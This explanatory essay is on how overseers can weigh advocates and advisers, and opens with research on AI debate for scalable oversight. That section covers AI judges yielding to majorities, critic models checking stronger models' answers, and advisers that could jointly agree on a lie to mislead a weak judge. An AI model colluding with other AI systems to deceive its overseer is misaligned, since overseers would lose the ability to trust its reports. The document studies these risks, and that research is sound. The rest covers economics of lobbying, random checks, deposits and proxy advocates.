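| GPT-4o | 86 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72 | 48 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so a debate could do little to raise their accuracy but could lower it a lot. To imitate the human participants, the researchers instructed half the judges to hold a false general belief. Debate then significantly improved the overall accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it started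 with a true belief and less accurate when it started with a false one.

When AI judges discussed a debate, they tended to side with the majority. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Extra judges added little when they were all copies of the same model, just as disciples add little to the word of Goldman's guru.

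A judge can also miss a point that a debater has made well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it.

### Using a critic to mark answers

Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, so they need judges who can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes a weak judge better at this. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could either agree with the answer or attack it. The judge then marked the answer right or wrong. The researchers could automatically check the answers to all 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

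Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The gains were 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those three pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two.

Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairings were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. For example, if the critic names an input that would make a program fail, the judge can try that input even if it could not have written the program. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection rather than check it. It had worked through the problem itself in 82 percent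 of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31 percent with one.

Rebuttals after the critic's first statement had almost no effect on the verdicts, so one independent objection was enough in these tasks. With only five pairings, the researchers could not fully separate the effects of the two conditions from those of the models' general ability. They measured how well the judges marked answers but did not train a model on the marks.

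### Letting the advisers settle it themselves

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, questioned whether advisers should argue at all. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that two strong models had answered differently, with one of them right. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer. In the cooperative version, the two models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A much weaker model then chose the final answer.

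| What the judge received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate opinions | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

After a debate, the judge did about as well as if it had picked between the two advisers at random. It did better when each adviser explained its answer without replying to the other. This cooperative version helped the weakest judges most, but stronger judges did about three percentage points better with debate, perhaps because they could follow the arguments.

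The cooperative version worked mainly by leaving the judge little to decide. The advisers agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and one judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers examined. That judge therefore had almost no protection when the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They assume that the advisers are honestly trying to find the truth, but advisers who shared an interest in misleading the judge could agree on a lie.

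On these questions, the more reliable adviser's original answer was right 64.6 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than the judge was after a cooperative discussion. A judge who knew which adviser in each pair was more reliable could therefore have skipped the discussion and used that adviser's original answer.

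## What rules can an overseer adopt, and what does each cost?

An overseer seldom knows in advance which adviser is more reliable, but she can set a rule for deciding before any advocate reaches her. She can refuse to hear some advocates, check part of what they claim, make it harder to approach her, or pay someone to speak for people who would otherwise stay silent. Other options include reviewing files that drew no complaint, giving officials longer terms, and hearing advocates on opposing sides.

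### Deciding without listening

People who depend on a decision spend time trying to influence it. Milgrom and Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990), call the resulting losses influence costs. Employees lobby or polish their credentials when they could be working, and managers make worse decisions because they act on slanted information. The term also covers whatever the organisation gives up to discourage lobbying.

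A manager could announce that she will ignore all lobbying, but she would later want to break her word. Suppose she promises to promote whoever produces the most this year. When she chooses, the year's work is already done, and the candidate with the best credentials may look more suitable for the new post. Employees who foresee this will spend the year building their credentials. To convince them that she will keep her promise, she needs a rule she cannot set aside.

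In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key staff large bonuses. A Tenneco executive explained that the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone", and within a year 34 percent of Houston's managers had left. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives misjudged the effect of cutting pay and that employees elsewhere in the company envied the bonuses. We can't tell from the case how much each contributed.

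Milgrom (1988) argues in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that organisations should limit managers' discretion most over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. Suppose 20 employees each spend five hours lobbying over who gets which office. Assigning offices by seniority would avoid those 100 hours of lobbying. If a careful choice would be worth only ten more hours of work to the firm, the rule saves a net 90 hours. Seniority would be a poor way to choose a chief safety inspector, since the wrong choice could do far more harm than 100 hours of lobbying.

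Japanese firms of the time promoted people largely by seniority and kept pay differences small, so employees could take part in decisions with less reason to slant what they said. Under such rules, though, less qualified people end up in some important posts, and information that somebody could have supplied goes unused. An overseer who grants licences by a fixed formula will likewise refuse some applicants who have good reasons that the formula leaves out.

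### Hiding who will decide

A milder rule lets people speak but hides whose opinion will count. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this rule among Chinese civil servants. An earlier version, *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2020), describes the design in detail. The participants were 3,785 graduates on two-year contracts, most of whom hoped for permanent posts. Each had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and needed a good report from one of them.

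The researchers chose the evaluating supervisor at random. They told two thirds of the graduates who it was at the start of the year, and the rest only at the end. They did not tell the supervisors, although some found out, probably from the graduates. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7. The figures below come from VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022).

| | Evaluator known | Evaluator hidden |
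|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's rating minus the other supervisor's | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Average rating from colleagues | 5.12 | 5.34 |

Because the evaluator was chosen at random, the gap of 0.22 shows that graduates who knew who would evaluate them managed to please that person. The 2020 version mentions favours such as making the supervisor coffee or collecting his children from school. But the published article finds that part of the effort was real work, shifted towards tasks the evaluator could see and cared about. The evaluator's higher rating was therefore partly deserved, but misleading about the graduate's work as a whole.

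Colleagues' opinions did not affect anyone's career, so the graduates had little reason to try to please them. Pay provides a second check on whether performance improved. Nurses in township clinics earned about 20 yuan extra for each night shift. Those with a hidden evaluator made over 110 yuan a month more than the others, equal to the extra pay for nearly six more shifts. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mainly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but de Janvry and colleagues found no sign that hiding the evaluator affected who left.

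Suppose a graduate has two supervisors, and courting either one takes effort worth 4 but gains him 6 if that supervisor is the evaluator. If he knows who the evaluator is, he courts that person and comes out 2 ahead. If he doesn't know, courting either supervisor gains him only 3 on average, so he courts neither and spends the time on work that both will value. But if courting took effort worth only 2, he would court both, and hiding the evaluator would double the flattery. The graduates do not appear to have courted both supervisors, but an advocate who can approach ten reviewers as easily as one might court all ten.

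Hiding the evaluator's identity also helped less when one supervisor knew much more than the other about the graduate's work. An overseer's office that draws the reviewer's name after submissions close therefore needs several people competent to judge the case. This takes more staff time than having one specialist follow it throughout.

### Checking a few claims

An overseer who cannot judge claims herself can pay an outside expert to check some of them. Suppose a false claim gains an advocate 10 if she believes it and costs him 40 if the expert exposes it. If the expert checks a share p of all claims, chosen at random, lying does not pay when

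(1 − p) × 10 ≤ p × 40

which requires p to be at least 20 percent. She can therefore deter lies in 100 claims by paying for 20 checks. With a penalty of 90, ten checks would be enough. If the expert overlooked half of the false claims, she would need 40 checks at the original penalty.

The expert may also condemn true claims by mistake. If he does so 5 percent of the time, an honest advocate has a 1 percent chance of paying the penalty, for an expected loss of 0.4. That is enough to silence someone with only 0.3 to gain, though not someone with 10 to gain. People with small individual stakes, such as the electricity customers who each lose $4 a year, are already the least likely to complain. The penalty also has to be one the advocate can pay, because a company with no assets loses little when the expert exposes it.

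### Letting the advocate choose what to check

A single claim often has too many parts to check. In 2004, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied this problem for a listener who has time to verify only some of what a speaker says.

Suppose a proposal has two merits, safety and value for money, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The overseer wants to approve it if the scores add up to at least 1, but she can check only one. If she picks one at random, her best rule is to approve when that score is at least 0.5, and she is wrong a quarter of the time.

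She can do better by letting the advocate choose, although he wants approval regardless. He will show her the higher score, m. The other score is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to m, so the chance that the total reaches 1 is

(2m − 1) / m

This is at least one half when m is at least 2/3. If she approves only proposals that meet this higher standard, she is wrong just one time in six. Most of her mistakes favour lopsided proposals. Of 100 proposals, she wrongly approves about 11 that are excellent in one respect and poor in the other, and wrongly refuses about six that are fairly good in both.

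Gao (2019), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, analyses a similar case in a chapter written with Ian Ball. A seller wants a sale however bad the product is, and the buyer can check one of its features, each of which is either good or bad. Nothing the seller said would be credible if she couldn't check, but because she can, he can usefully tell her which features to consider checking. If he names one feature, it will be good unless all of them are bad. If he names several without ranking them, the one she checks is less likely to be good, but she learns more about the whole product from a good result.

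The buyer and the seller can both gain from this conversation, but only if the price is low enough. At a high price, the buyer needs nearly every feature to be good, so she would rather check one that the seller did not name. If he expected her to do that, he would name his worst features, and his advice would become useless to her.

### Fees, deposits and caps

The benefits overseer receives 80 complaints, of which only 16 are justified. Charging a fee to complain could make complaints informative again, as long as the fee is more than a rightly refused applicant can expect to gain from a mistaken review. If the benefit is worth $1,000 and she reviews every complaint but gets one in ten wrong, that expected gain is $100. The fee would then have to be more than $100, and wronged applicants would have to pay it too.

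A deposit that she returns to successful complainants is kinder. The rightly refused applicant would lose it nine times out of ten, so $112 is enough to deter him:

0.1 × $1,000 − 0.9 × $112 ≈ −$1

A wronged applicant would lose it only one time in ten, so it would cost him about $11 on average.

To pay the deposit, an applicant must have $112 to spare while he waits, and he is applying for unemployment benefit. Suppose six of the 16 wronged applicants can't afford it. The overseer then receives ten complaints, all justified. If she has time to review 24 files and her reviews are accurate, she will correct those ten errors and one or two more by opening other files at random. Without the deposit she would have found only five. The deposit therefore more than doubles the number of errors she corrects, but the applicants it keeps from complaining are the poorest.

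She could waive the deposit for anyone too poor to pay. If rightly refused applicants are as likely to be poor as wrongly refused ones, 24 of them will also complain for free, and six of the 30 free complaints will be valid. She should open the ten complaints that came with a deposit and then 14 of the free ones, which will reveal about 13 errors. The waiver helps her slightly and gives a wronged applicant without savings nearly an even chance of a hearing.

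An overseer can cap how much advocates submit. A page limit stops an advocate from burying an awkward fact among trivial ones, but it also hurts honest advocates with complicated cases. A limit of one submission per organisation favours advocates who can set up more organisations. For example, a company with 30 subsidiaries can file 30 submissions, while a tenants' group files one. Caps are safest where the overseer can tell who is behind each submission.

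### Answering arguments instead of counting letters

Suppose 20,000 emails make the same three arguments against a rule, and 40 letters make another twelve. An agency that goes by volume will hardly notice the twelve arguments in the letters. If it instead sorts the messages by argument and answers each argument once, it will consider all fifteen, and the email campaign will gain nothing by repeating its three. American law takes a similar approach, requiring agencies to respond to the significant points in public comments but, as Marcum and Paine noted, not to the number of comments.

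The agency needs someone who can tell whether two messages make the same argument and whether that argument matters, which is hard for an overseer who cannot follow the reasoning. The overseer also has to weigh the arguments without simply counting them. If the side with more arguments won, advocates would split one objection into ten, and a language model could supply 200 different weak objections as easily as 200 copies of one.

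If a board wants to know how many residents object to a charge on gas heaters, it could survey a random sample. If 400 randomly chosen residents all answered, the board's estimate would be within about five percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. The board would learn more from this than from 20,000 emails solicited by a campaign. But many residents would not answer, and some of those who did would never have thought about the charge before.

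### Paying someone to speak for the quiet

*Perilous Proxies* (Stein 2012) uses the term "proxy advocate" for a public office whose job is to argue before another public body for people who cannot easily represent themselves. Most are state consumer advocates, which argue for utility customers in price reviews. In 1976, Ohio's utilities spent $4.9 million on hearings that won them $665 million in price increases. The state's consumer counsel then had about $2.25 million a year, enough to reply to the utilities but not to match their spending.

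Consumer advocate offices appear to work. Fremeth and colleagues found that commissions in states with these offices allowed utilities a return on equity 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions in other states did, equivalent to a 3.7 percent cut in the average utility's operating income.

It is less certain which customers benefit. Stein describes earlier research by Holburn and Spiller in which households paid at least 2 percent more where there was an advocate, while commercial customers received the savings. The later study, by Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, found that households paid less relative to other customers. It controls for unobserved differences between states, so it is probably the better guide. But the danger suggested by the earlier result is real, because a proxy advocate also has to decide which of its clients to listen to.

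The federal Office of Rail Public Counsel, created in the 1970s, was supposed to represent communities and rail users who might otherwise go unheard. In energy cases it sought the views of the National Coal Association and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electricity companies. In Canada, *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (Ivey Business School, 2016) reported that large industrial and commercial groups dominated consumer representation at the province's energy hearings.

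Funding is another weakness. Ten states put the advocate inside the commission it argues before. A commission that controls the advocate's budget has a reason to keep it small, because every submission makes more work for the commission. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American air fares, had a consumer office with three lawyers and a budget of $220,000. The office took part in nine fare cases and won two.

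Stein concludes that independence helps state advocates, but that federal advocates do better when something, such as handling consumers' complaints, keeps them in touch with the people they represent. The conclusion about federal advocates is based on three short-lived offices.

### Choosing an overseer who will face pressure

A legislature can allow for lobbying when it appoints the overseer. In a model by Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, an industry wants no regulation, and a regulator proposes a rule knowing that the industry will lobby to weaken it. A stricter rule attracts more lobbying, which is a burden to her. She therefore settles for a rule that is weaker than she would like by

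β / 2α

where β is the burden on her of each unit of lobbying, and α measures how expensive lobbying is for the industry.

If β is 2 and α is 0.5, the shortfall is 2. A legislature that wants a strictness of 10 should therefore appoint a regulator who wants 12. A regulator who wanted 2 or less would give the industry everything it asked for, and the industry would not have to lobby.

The legislature has to estimate the pressure correctly. If lobbying became twice as expensive, the shortfall would halve, and the regulator who wanted 12 would deliver 11. The model also assumes that she knows as much about the facts as the industry does, so opposing it doesn't deprive her of information. Many regulators, however, depend on industry for information. Groll and O'Halloran cite work by Gailmard and Patty in which a regulator gets that information only if her aims are closer to the industry's. A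 tough appointee may resist pressure well but learn little, as Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk would also predict. Groll and O'Halloran do not test their model's predictions.

### Deciding how much to hear

*Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) shows that giving an adviser limited time can be worse than either hearing everything or hearing nothing. In the paper's model, the adviser and the overseer agree on the ideal decision but disagree about which mistakes matter most.

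In one example, an owner has to set budgets for two products, and her manager knows the right figures. Getting the first budget right is worth 98 to her, and the second is worth 2. Each issue she listens to takes effort worth 25. The manager has the same priorities, but if she listens to only one issue, they may settle into talking about either product.

| Issues she hears | Net gain if they discuss the important one first | Net gain if they discuss the minor one first |
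|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 73 | −23 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The bad outcome can last because the owner assumes every report is about the minor product, so the manager cannot tell her about the other. If she expects this, she should hear about both products, or about neither if each issue took effort worth 60. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that an overseer who expects the worst should listen to everything if the average issue is worth the effort, and otherwise to nothing. One who expects the best should start with the most valuable issue and stop when the next is not worth the effort.

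A manager with different priorities can be safer. Suppose he cares about the total budget and the difference between the two products, and reports one of those figures. Each figure is worth 50 to the owner, so she is left with 25 whichever one he reports.

These advisers all want the same result as the overseer. An adviser who wanted a different result would have a reason to fill a short meeting with minor matters, as in Persson's account of advocates who use up the overseer's time. She can probably reduce this risk by announcing beforehand which question she will decide, if she knows enough to pick the important one.

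### Matching the rule to the loudness

| Rule | Loudness it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide by a fixed rule | Personal lobbying | Useful information goes unheard |
| Hide who will decide | Personal lobbying of one reviewer | Several reviewers must know the case |
| Check a random share of claims | Confident false claims | Experts' fees, and silence from honest people with little at stake |
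| Let the advocate choose what to check | Confidence about the whole case | Approval of lopsided proposals |
| Require a deposit | Numbers | Silence from people without savings |
| Cap submissions | Numbers and length | Harm to complicated cases, and an advantage for those who can split themselves up |
| Answer each argument once | Numbers | Skilled staff, and no measure of how many people care |
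| Fund a proxy advocate | Unequal spending | Public money, and drift towards the best-organised clients |
| Appoint a tougher overseer | Sustained pressure from one side | Excessive strictness if pressure falls, and less information from industry |
| Listen to everything or nothing | Minor issues that take up her time | Long hours or ignorance |
| Review some quiet files | Complaints | Time spent on decisions that were mostly right |
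| Lengthen officials' terms | Publicity | Bad officials stay longer |
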